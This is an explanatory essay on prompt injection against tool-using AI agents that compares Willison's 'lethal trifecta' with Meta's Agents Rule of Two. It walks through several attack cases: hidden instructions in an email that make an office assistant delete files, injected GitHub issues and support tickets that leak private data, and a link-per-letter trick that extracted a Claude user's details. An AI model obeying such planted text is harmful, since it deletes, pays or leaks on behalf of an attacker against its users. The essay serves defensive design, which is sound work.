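# Prompt injection harms beyond data theft: how risk models treat hijacked agents that delete, pay, post or alter systems

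## How an agent can be hijacked, and the harm it can do without leaking data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for someone by calling tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can trigger, such as searching a mailbox, deleting a file or sending a bank transfer. Definitions of an agent usually include the power to change things. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that, among other things, modifies its environment through tools or through messages to other agents.

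In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The best-known rule of thumb for spotting an exposed agent, software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers agents that change things. This wider scope matters because a hijacked agent can empty a folder or pay the wrong person without leaking any private data.

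### An office assistant and a supplier's email

Suppose a small manufacturing firm uses an AI office assistant. Each morning, an employee in accounts asks it to read the suppliers' emails, save the invoices in the firm's file store and pay whatever is due. The assistant has tools to read email, to save, move and delete files, and to make payments.

The model works from its context window, the text it takes in each time it produces output. At the start, the window holds the developer's standing instructions and the employee's request. The model then produces a line in a fixed format that calls a tool, such as the one that fetches unread mail. Ordinary software around the model detects that line, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model produces its next step from this longer text, and the loop continues until the task is finished. One run of the loop, with one context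 window, is a session, and each new session starts with an empty window.

The text of a supplier's email therefore enters the same window as the employee's request. Suppose an attacker posing as a packaging supplier emails an invoice to the accounts mailbox and adds a paragraph below it in white letters on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the firm has moved to a new filing system and that the assistant must empty the old contracts folder before it handles any invoice. If the model's next output is a call to delete the folder, the software runs the call, and the assistant is now a hijacked agent. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never had access to the assistant and only wrote text that it would later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the assistant.

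Agents can be hijacked because language models cannot tell instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the problem with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely, because a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing and a programmer can mark input as data only. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the same cause: agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

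### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long rested on three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read data. Integrity means that data and systems change only when someone with the right to change them wants the change. Availability means that people can use the data and systems they depend on when they need them.

An assistant that emails the firm's price list to a competitor breaks confidentiality. Security writers call this exfiltration. An assistant that deletes the contracts folder reveals no secrets, but it causes a loss of availability because the firm can no longer look up what it agreed with its suppliers. A payment to the attacker's account breaks integrity because nobody with authority at the firm wanted to make it. So does a false notice on the firm's website. Altering a setting can also break integrity, for example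 by raising a payment limit. A new password that locks out the accounts department causes a loss of availability as well.

The sorting is rough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe prompt injections as violating "confidentiality or integrity" and include deleted files among their examples, which others would class as a loss of availability. The label matters little here, since none of these cases requires private data to leave the firm. Availability can also fail when nothing is deleted. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an injected email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline even though the message still exists.

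### Kinds of harmful change

A state-changing action is a tool call that alters something outside the agent's context window. The harmful ones fall into six kinds. The accounts assistant could carry out the first two with the tools it already has, and the other four if the firm gave it a few more.

| Kind of change | What the office assistant might do | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Empty the folder of signed contracts | The employer, and the employee who needs the files |
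| Money | Pay a genuine invoice into the attacker's account | The employer, and the supplier who goes unpaid |
| Published content | Post a false product recall on the firm's website | Customers who believe it, and the employer's reputation |
| Permissions and configuration | Raise the limit above which a payment needs a second signature | The employer, usually later, when someone exploits the change |
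| Physical devices | Switch off a cold store through the building controls | The owner of the goods, and anyone whose safety depends on the device |
| The agent's own memory | Save a note with false bank details for a supplier | Whoever relies on the assistant in a later session |

Hijacking an agent often harms someone other than the person who set it to work. In one of CAISI's test attacks, the injected instructions were to email everyone the user was due to meet that day, addressing each by name and including a link that the attacker could control. The recipients would be at risk even though they had no say in whether the user ran an agent.

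Injected text normally disappears with the context window that held it, so a new session protects against it. Some agents, however, keep notes from one session to the next, which removes that protection. Chu describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In the office example, the agent would then pay the wrong account even though every email in the inbox that morning was genuine.

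An attacker can combine damage with theft. Another of CAISI's test attacks tried to make the agent email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and then send the user a ransom demand. A firm that looked only at the leak would miss the deletion, which puts pressure on the victim to pay.

### Why the damaging call looks authorised

The hijacked assistant logs in with its own credentials, which the firm has authorized to delete files, so the file store detects no break-in when the assistant deletes the contracts. The bank detects none when the assistant makes the payment, because the firm has authorized it to make payments too.

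Computer scientists call this pattern the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use that authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the bills. The company lost its billing information, but nobody outside it learned anything.

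Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was to make the user hand over the right to write to a file together with the file's name, so that a user without that right could not lend it to the compiler. The office assistant is in a similar position, with authority from the firm and words from a stranger. But Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to it, because the compiler received the file name as a separate item, while a context window holds the stranger's words and the employee's as one text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose risk a designer can reduce but not remove.

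He therefore advises designers to estimate the damage by assuming that a successful injection does whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the accounts assistant, that means an outsider logged in to the file store and the bank account. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since many attacks fail or achieve less than the attacker hoped, but it lets the firm work out the damage from the list of tools without guessing at the wording of future emails.

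### Whether software can filter out injected text

These harms matter more because filters cannot reliably catch hostile text before the model acts on it. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat most published defences by adapting to them.

Since then the best models have become much harder to hijack. In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because entrants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. By July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded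 against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran those tests on its own product with two extra safeguards switched on, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Part of the success therefore comes from blocking actions, whatever text prompted them, and not just from filtering text.

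Even a low success rate produces many hijacks if an attacker can email enough firms. If the 2.0% rate held for real inboxes, which is very uncertain, sending fifteen emails to each of a thousand firms with the same assistant would hijack it at about twenty of them.

Independent tests of separate defences are less encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a program rewrote to suit each one. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on one model, let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Some defences held up, especially those that work at the level of the whole system. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way of training models against injection, leaves open whether its method is robust to adaptive attackers. An automated attacker made no progress against most of the configurations tested, but the paper does not count this as proof of robustness, because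 such a failure is little evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker that could make progress.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no filter on the text could ever be enough, because a harmful email need not contain anything that looks like an order to a machine. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on that claim if it is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. Any rule for such claims must therefore either block honest colleagues or let in liars. When they tested two detectors on emails that differed only in such a clause, the detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated attacker that manipulated context in this way succeeded against an email assistant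 96.7% of the time, while fixed attacks had succeeded against the same assistant less than 1% of the time.

The argument is explicitly informal, and it depends on the assistant having no evidence beyond the email itself. An accounts department that phones a supplier before accepting new bank details does have such evidence, but that check happens outside the text, so the argument still holds for filters. Better models and layered safeguards can make hijacking rare, but the firm must still plan for emails that get through.

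### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do the same damage without being attacked. The assistant might misread a request to clear out old drafts and delete the signed contracts too, or pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent it twice. Meta lists agent mistakes as a separate threat and does not claim that its rule addresses them.

The harm from a mistake is a matter of chance and may well be trivial, but an attacker picks the target, goes for the largest payment and can keep trying. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times against a 2024 Claude model, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The remedies only partly overlap. Blocking strangers' emails doesn't stop the assistant from misreading the employee's request, whereas a backup of the contracts folder helps in both cases. The file store's log will contain the same entry either way, showing that the assistant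 deleted a folder using valid credentials. To find out whether anyone intended the deletion, an investigator needs the text that was in the context window at the time.

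## The case for a risk model centred on data theft

A firm that expects some hostile emails to get through needs a quick way to tell which of its agents are exposed. Willison supplied one for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), warning that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

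### Why theft needs all three capabilities

Once the accounts assistant can read the mailbox and the file store, it has access to both private data and untrusted content. The contracts are private, and anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to it. If the assistant can also send email, a single injected paragraph is enough to make it forward the contracts to a stranger.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without outside emails, the attacker cannot instruct the assistant. Without the file store and the mailbox's private messages, a hijacked assistant has nothing secret to send. Without an outbound channel, the assistant might still open every contract on the attacker's orders, but the contents would stay inside the firm.

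Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as "external communication", even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link to click. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) describes a common trick in which an attacker uses injected text to tell the model to put an image in its answer and add the private data to the end of the image's web address. When the image loads on the user's screen, the request sends the data to the attacker's server, which logs it.

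Removing a capability works however good the injection is. Filters can't guarantee this, which is why Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security. He argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025) that removing one of the three capabilities is the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack. If the assistant has no outbound channel, even a persuasive malicious email can't make it send the contracts, because it has no tool for sending them.

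### Arguments for covering only theft

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, the attack described in his June post, and he never presented it as a full account of what can go wrong. The narrow scope also makes it easy to use. A developer can answer three yes-or-no questions about an agent's tools without knowing how injections work. A rule for every kind of harm would also require judging which actions are harmful, and people would disagree about some of them, such as moving an invoice to another folder. In November 2025 Willison wrote that after several years of trying to explain prompt injection to developers, he had had the most success with the trifecta.

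The rule is harder to follow for users who add their own tools than for developers who choose a product's tools. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets people mix tools from different suppliers. Someone who installs a calendar tool and later a web search tool may complete the trifecta without noticing. Willison's June post told users that they needed to avoid the combination themselves, but in his August talk he said it is not reasonable to ask end users to watch for it.

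Theft also deserves special attention because nobody can take back stolen data. The firm can restore a deleted folder from a backup, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but a competitor who has read the price list will still know the prices. Passwords are a partial exception, since the firm can replace them. The permanence of data theft doesn't show that other harms matter less, since deleting the only copy of a contract is just as permanent.

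Focusing on data theft is also practical, because the accounts assistant can't do its job without reading invoices and supplier emails but rarely needs to contact an address that nobody at the firm has approved. Willison made the same point in June 2026 about Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. He called the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful (*30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*).

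### The record of theft exploits

The trifecta also fits many known attacks. Willison's June post lists 14 cases in which people had shown that products were vulnerable to this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks just before the post. His archive of such attacks was still growing in July 2026, with *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*.

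In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack on agents that used GitHub's official MCP tools. GitHub hosts public and private software projects, and anyone can file a report, called an issue, on a public one. The researchers filed an issue saying that the project's author deserved more recognition and asking for a list of the author's other projects. When the user asked the agent to look at the issues, it publicly proposed a change to the project that included descriptions of the user's private projects. The GitHub tools alone supplied all three capabilities, letting the agent read text from outsiders, read private data and publish.

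Two months later the security company General Analysis described a similar weakness in the MCP tools for Supabase, a database service. In its scenario, a developer asks an agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to copy a table of secret access tokens into a new message on the same ticket, where the attacker can read it. The outbound channel is a write to the firm's own database, and Willison pointed out that Supabase's recommended read-only setting removes that channel.

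A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to close every channel for data theft. Anthropic's Claude can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, and it has a tool for fetching web pages. To stop leaks, Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

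Most of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and the vendors promptly fixed almost all of those in Willison's June list. In September 2025 he told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way. The attacks are strong evidence that the three capabilities together are enough for theft, since the same pattern worked on products from many companies. They don't establish that theft is more common than damage, because Willison was collecting examples of theft.

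### An assistant that passes the test and deletes the contracts

Now suppose the firm applies the trifecta to its accounts assistant. The firm removes the tools for sending email and making payments, blocks web requests, and stops the assistant's answers from loading images or showing links. The assistant can still read the mailbox and can save, move and delete files. It has access to private data and untrusted content but cannot communicate externally, so it passes.

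If the assistant follows the hidden paragraph in the fake packaging supplier's email, it can still delete the contracts folder and any other folder the paragraph names. The firm has closed every outbound channel, but deleting a file doesn't require one. No data leaves the firm, and the attacker may never find out whether the deletion worked.

Blocking access to private data instead leaves a similar gap. An agent that reads public comments and updates the firm's public website may hold no secrets, yet a hostile comment could make it post a false product recall. Only removing untrusted content prevents both theft and damage by injection. Willison considers that pretty difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model, and the accounts assistant would lose the supplier emails it exists to process. The easiest way to pass the test therefore leaves the file store exposed.

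The trifecta prevents some harmful changes by accident. A firm that interprets "external communication" strictly will also remove the payment tool, because the reference line on a bank transfer can carry a few words to the attacker. Supabase's read-only setting would also stop an injected ticket from altering the database. But the trifecta does not cover deleting a folder or raising a payment limit, because neither action sends information to anyone.

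Willison's own examples include harms that blocking data theft would not prevent. In the hostile email he made up for his June post, the attacker asks the assistant to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. Without an outbound channel, the forwarding would fail, but the assistant could still delete the messages. Three days later he discussed a report by the security company Cato Networks on an attack through support tickets against tools from the software company Atlassian. In Cato's description, the attacker could obtain internal data or the agent could alter it. Willison called it a classic trifecta attack and recommended requiring a person to confirm any reply that an attacker could see. That would prevent the leak, but the agent could still alter the data.

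### Incomplete, but not wrong

Willison has acknowledged this limit. In his August 2025 talk, he said tools that can cause damage without leaking data bring "a whole other set of problems", and that exposing such a system to malicious instructions might by itself cause trouble. In a November post praising Meta's Agents Rule of Two, he wrote that the trifecta leaves out plenty of "even nastier risks" than data theft.

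The trifecta is a model of data theft, so it would be wrong if attackers could steal data through an agent that lacked one of the three capabilities. Nobody stole the deleted contracts, so their loss shows that the model is incomplete, not that it is wrong. An incomplete model can still be useful if people know which harms it leaves out.

Paul's attack on Claude is consistent with the trifecta rule. Anthropic had tried to close the outbound channel, but it overlooked one that was still open, and the data got out. This defence of the rule is correct, but it makes the rule close to true by definition, because any data that reached an attacker must have had some way out. The rule's practical value then depends on whether a developer can find every channel, which is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

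The more common mistake is to treat an agent that passes the test as safe. Willison's wording may encourage this. He wrote in June that for people who mix their own tools, "the only way to stay safe" is to avoid the combination. That makes avoiding it necessary for protection against theft, but a hurried reader can easily forget that the advice was about theft and assume that avoiding the combination is enough to be safe. The name may also contribute, since calling the combination "lethal" suggests that anything less is not a serious danger.

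Later explanations have dropped the limit. In a page of technical notes, *Prompt Injection and the Lethal Trifecta*, waggertron writes that removing any one part means "the worst-case is neutralized". For the accounts assistant, the worst case may well be the deletion of every file in its store. The newsletter learnagentic, in *What Is the Lethal Trifecta?*, attributes every successful prompt injection breach of an agent on the public record since 2025 to the combination of all three parts. A developer who believed that would have little reason to examine the risk from the delete tool.

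Other writers have changed the three capabilities themselves. Willison said in his August talk that people tend to guess what a new term means, and that he chose "lethal trifecta" because it gives them nothing to guess from. This hasn't entirely worked, since a glossary entry, Envisioning's *Lethal Trifecta* (2026), attributes the term to him but lists untrusted input, sensitive tools that can take actions, and memory that lasts between sessions. This version does mention harmful tools, but the accounts assistant would also pass this test if it kept no memory, even though it could still delete the contracts.

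### Willison's advice in 2026

Willison kept using the trifecta in 2026, defining it by the same three capabilities when he discussed Lockdown Mode in June. But his advice about agents increasingly covered what they can do as well as what they can leak. The posts are in his archive *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*.

Later in June Willison wrote about Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but said he still wouldn't recommend deploying a production system in which prompt injection could cause "irreversible damage". That standard applies to deletion as much as to theft. It is also more lenient in one respect, because an assistant whose deletions the firm can undo might meet it. The challenge tested theft, so the failed attempts are weak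 evidence about whether a different email could have made the assistant delete something.

In August Anthropic turned on "auto mode", in which a separate model checks the agent's actions before they run, by default for most users of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in tests it had commissioned. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and wrote that he would put more effort into running agents so that they "don't have access to data or tools that can cause harm". This is his clearest step beyond data theft, although in the same post he listed deleted files and wiped databases as examples of accidents, separately from prompt injection.

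Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It made the agent run a malicious file from a downloaded archive, and Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't prompt injection in the classic sense. Willison, who had been asking for sandboxing since March, also agreed with Rehberger that where an attack is possible, the only safe way to run agents is in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. A sandbox limits damage as well as theft, but it only protects things outside it. It suits a programming agent that can work on a copy of the code. The accounts assistant has to save invoices in the firm's real file store, so a sandbox that let it do its job would also have to give it access to some files an attacker might want to destroy.

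## Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta published the Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, four and a half months after Willison's post on the trifecta. Like the trifecta, it lists three properties that are dangerous together, but one of them covers an agent's ability to change things as well as to send data out. The accounts assistant that can delete files but has no outbound channel therefore passes Willison's test but fails Meta's.

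### What the rule requires

Meta's three properties are:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally

An agent may have at most two of these within one session. If a task needs all three and can't be split by starting a new session with an empty context window, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

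The diagram in Meta's post lists private user data, company secrets, production settings and source code as examples of [B]. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, later explained that [B] includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. He said an agent without [B] can still write and communicate freely, as long as the systems involved don't matter for its user's "critical security outcomes".

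The accounts assistant has all three properties because it reads suppliers' emails, can open the contracts and can delete them. Blocking its outbound channel doesn't remove [C], because the assistant can still change the file store. Even saving an invoice changes state, so on a strict reading someone would have to approve every save. The firm could avoid that with ordinary software that lets the assistant add new files to the invoice folder but refuses any call that would overwrite or delete a file. Meta currently prefers to meet the rule with human approval and software guardrails of this general kind.

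Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. It claims that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk, meaning the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. This is clearly true when a developer removes a tool, since an assistant without a delete tool cannot delete anything, but less clearly true when the developer keeps the tool and relies on a person to refuse bad requests.

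### Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta names two sources for its rule, the lethal trifecta and a policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers added the policy to their security documentation in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had already linked to the policy in August, after Alex Russell pointed out that it resembled the trifecta.

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C or C++, a bug can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. An attacker can exploit such a bug with a carefully malformed image or web page and take over the program. A program has high privilege if, for example, it can do anything its user can do. As of March 2019, memory corruption was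 the obvious cause of all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs.

A programmer whose code has all three properties can rewrite it in a memory-safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept input only from a source that Chromium can authenticate cryptographically. Chrome's security team generally won't approve new code with all three properties, but some older code still has them. For example, the process that handles network traffic on Windows is written in C++, takes in a lot of untrustworthy data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default.

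Two of these remedies can also be applied to agents: a developer can sandbox an agent or restrict whose text it reads. Agents have no counterpart to the safe language, because no language model reliably separates instructions from data. Meta's rule therefore makes most sense as a version of Chromium's in which the unsafe component is always present. On this reading, the rule divides high privilege into two properties, access to something that matters [B] and the ability to change it or send it somewhere [C].

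### What Meta added to the trifecta

The first capability in Meta's rule, "untrustworthy inputs," is the same as Willison's untrusted content, which he defined as any mechanism by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model.

Meta widened Willison's other two conditions. "Access to your private data" became "access to sensitive systems or private data", and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal data became the ability to "change state or communicate externally".

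Each addition covers agents that the other would miss. Suppose the manufacturing firm has a second agent that reads delivery companies' emails and adjusts the temperature of a cold store. It holds no private data, so the rule would still allow it if only the third capability were widened. The phrase "sensitive systems" covers this agent if the firm counts the cold store as sensitive. The words "change state" cover the accounts assistant, which has no outbound channel.

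The wider rule also limits the agent more, because the developer must restrict every write as well as close the outbound channel. The agent can still read and answer questions, but it can't finish most office tasks unless a person or a reliable check approves each change.

### The Email-Bot attack and its three repairs

Meta explains the rule with a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email containing instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them in a new email. The attack works because Email-Bot reads spam [A], can open the inbox [B] and can send mail to anyone [C].

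Meta describes three repairs, each of which removes one property:

- In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot processes messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the attacker's text never enters the context window.
- In the [AC] configuration, it has no access to sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment. The attacker's text arrives but can do no meaningful harm.
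- In the [AB] configuration, it can send new email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The [BC] repair is harder than it sounds. In notes on Meta's post, a security practitioner asked how anyone could separate spam from private email when both are in the same inbox. A bot that accepts new mail only from friends may still read a stranger's old message when it searches for context, so the developer would have to filter stored mail too.

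Meta also mentions a second attack on Email-Bot, in which the injected text makes it send phishing messages to the user's friends. Meta doesn't analyze this attack in detail, and the repairs work differently against it. Keeping out strangers' emails or using the test environment would stop it. A list of trusted recipients probably wouldn't, because the user's friends are the people most likely to be on it. A person who reads each draft might notice something odd, but a good phishing message looks ordinary.

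Both controls in Meta's [AB] repair apply only to sending, so if Email-Bot could also delete messages, they would not prevent a hostile email from making it empty the inbox. A developer who copied this worked example would therefore leave the delete tool unrestricted, even though the wording of [C] covers deletion and would require restricting it.

### Three more agents

Meta gives three further examples, one for each permitted pair.

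The travel assistant [AB] researches destinations on the web and uses a customer's private details to book trips. Its developer restricts [C] in two ways. A person must confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and the assistant may request only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. The confirmation protects the customer's money and is Meta's clearest use of the rule against a harmful change. The limit on addresses protects the customer's data, but it depends heavily on which sources are trusted, because Ayush Paul's attack on Claude worked through ready-made links on a page the attacker controlled.

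A developer can also remove a property without removing a tool. The travel assistant, for example, can still book and pay once the customer agrees. In notes on Meta's post, the practitioner welcomed this as an alternative to blocking a capability, since the developer only narrows what the agent can pass to its tools. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the label [AB] what the agent can do. Two travel assistants with the same label could differ a great deal in safety, depending on how clearly each one describes the payment the customer is asked to confirm.

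The browsing researcher [AC] fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary websites, then reads the results to decide what to do next. Its developer removes [B] by running the browser in a restrictive sandbox with no saved logins and by limiting the private information the agent receives beyond the user's first request. A hostile page can still hijack the agent and make it submit forms on public sites, but the agent can't act through the user's bank or email account because the browser isn't logged in to either. Willison objected to calling this pair "safe", which led Meta to relabel all three pairs in its diagram "lower risk".

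The internal coder [BC] writes and runs code across a company's own infrastructure. It needs to access and change some production systems, which real customers use. Asking a person to approve every change would defeat its purpose of working quickly and at scale. Its developer therefore removes [A] by using "author-lineage" to filter every data source, so that the agent receives only text written by people the company trusts. A person reviews anything the filter wrongly blocks.

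Of the three agents, the coder could do the most damage if its control failed, because nothing in the example limits what it does to production systems after hostile text gets through. The same practitioner thought filtering code by author sounded very difficult, because most commits, the saved changes in a project's history, lack a cryptographic signature. Without signatures, the filter has to rely on names that an attacker may be able to fake. Much of a company's code also comes from outside projects, and its error logs may contain text that customers typed.

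### Changing configuration within a session

Meta says it can be safe for an agent to move from one pair of properties to another during a session. It gives one example, in which an agent starts in [AC], reading the internet with no access to anything sensitive. The agent then makes a "one-way switch" to gain [B], disabling communication when it accesses internal systems.

The agent has to lose [C] at that point because it can't lose [A]. Any hostile text it read on the internet is still in its context window. The switch must also be one-way. Once the agent has read internal data, that data is in the window too, and if the developer turned communication back on, the hostile text could make the agent send the data out. The developer can restore communication safely only by starting a new session that carries over nothing the attacker wrote, even in a summary or saved note.

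Meta mentions only communication in this example. An agent that lost its outbound channel but kept its write access could still follow a web page's instructions to delete internal files. It would have to lose both to end up in [AB], as the rule requires.

The same reasoning allows other switches, though Meta leaves readers to work out the details. The accounts assistant could start the morning in [BC], paying invoices an employee approved the day before, while its context window contains nothing from outside the firm. It could then give up its payment and file-changing tools, open the new emails and prepare a list for the employee to check. A hostile email could put a false entry on that list but couldn't move any money that morning.

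Memory makes such arrangements harder to judge. In their notes, the practitioner asked whether "change state" in Meta's rule includes the agent's own internal state, and argued that including it would be crucial for agents that keep a permanent scratch pad. If internal state doesn't count, an assistant in [AB] could save an attacker's bank details as a note and use them the next morning in [BC], before reading any new email. Each session would comply with the rule, but the assistant would still pay the attacker.

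### A chain that fits theft better than damage

Meta lists three outcomes it wants to minimise: the exfiltration of private data, forced actions on a user's behalf and system disruption. It works through only one attack step by step, the theft from Email-Bot's inbox. Its general advice follows the same pattern, telling developers to prevent an attack from completing the full chain from [A] to [B] to [C].

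Data theft happens in separate steps. The hostile text arrives, the agent reads something private, and then the agent sends it out. A developer can allow the first two steps and still prevent the third, and the one-way switch depends on this chance to intervene before the data is sent.

Deleting the contracts folder doesn't require that sequence, because after the hostile email arrives, a single call to the delete tool both reaches the sensitive system and changes it. The assistant never has to read a contract, so a control that blocks outbound channels only after private data enters the context window would never trigger.

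The rule still covers damage. It forbids an unsupervised agent from having all three properties, whatever order an attacker uses them in, so the accounts assistant violates it. The guidance is weaker, because its examples help developers more with stopping data from leaving than with deciding which writes to block. Meta also doesn't say how to grade changes from harmless to ruinous.

### The limits Meta states

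Meta says the rule is only part of an agent's protection. An agent that satisfies it may still have excessive privileges, make things up or help an attacker in other ways. The rule also isn't meant to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an agent's answer. The accounts assistant could, for example, report a false invoice total, which becomes serious if an employee pays it.

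Meta says the rule supplements, but doesn't replace, common security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An internal coding agent could comply with the Rule of Two while holding administrator rights over every system in the company. If its author filter then let one hostile file through, the damage would depend on those rights, which the rule doesn't limit.

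A design that follows the rule can also fail. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, which matters because the rule relies on user approval when an agent needs all three properties. Meta recommends several layers of defence so that a single failure isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

Meta also expects that some popular uses won't fit the rule well, such as background tasks in which stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether "oversight agents", AI systems that check another agent's work, could give the approval instead. That would partly conflict with the reason for the rule, because an overseer built on a similar model might be hijacked by the same injected text. Ordinary software that checks a payment against a list of approved accounts doesn't have that weakness.

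For people who assemble their own tools, Meta suggests that tools connected through MCP could declare their Rule of Two configuration. The software running the agent could then check beforehand whether an action should go ahead, fail or wait for approval. Users wouldn't have to spot dangerous combinations themselves, although this would depend on suppliers labelling their tools honestly.

### How others have adopted and restated the rule

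Willison was among the first to endorse the rule. After reading Nasr and colleagues' results, he wrote that they strongly supported the rule as "the best practical advice" while there was no reliable defence against injection. Enterprise software and security vendors have since adopted it, often with different wording.

Wang, Chandrasekar and Kurupati (2026), writing for the security company Straiker in *5 Principles for Securing AI Agents (Based on Frontier Lab Consensus)*, say that Meta's rule requires human oversight for an agent that has access to sensitive data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally. This version leaves out both of Meta's additions to the lethal trifecta, so a firm that followed it would let the accounts assistant run unsupervised with its delete tool.

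In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that Meta's rule generalises Willison's idea. He lists the rule's properties as processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems and "changing state externally". His version keeps the part about damage but omits private data and external communication. Sending an email presumably counts as changing state externally, but loading an image from an attacker's server arguably doesn't, so a literal reader could miss that route for data theft.

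*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, presents a version of the lethal trifecta that is closer to the Rule of Two. Its third part is the ability to "communicate with or act upon external services", and its list of consequences includes installing software and changing system configurations as well as stealing data. But the first part is still access to private data on the user's device, so the agent that runs the cold store would not count as dangerous, because it has no such access.

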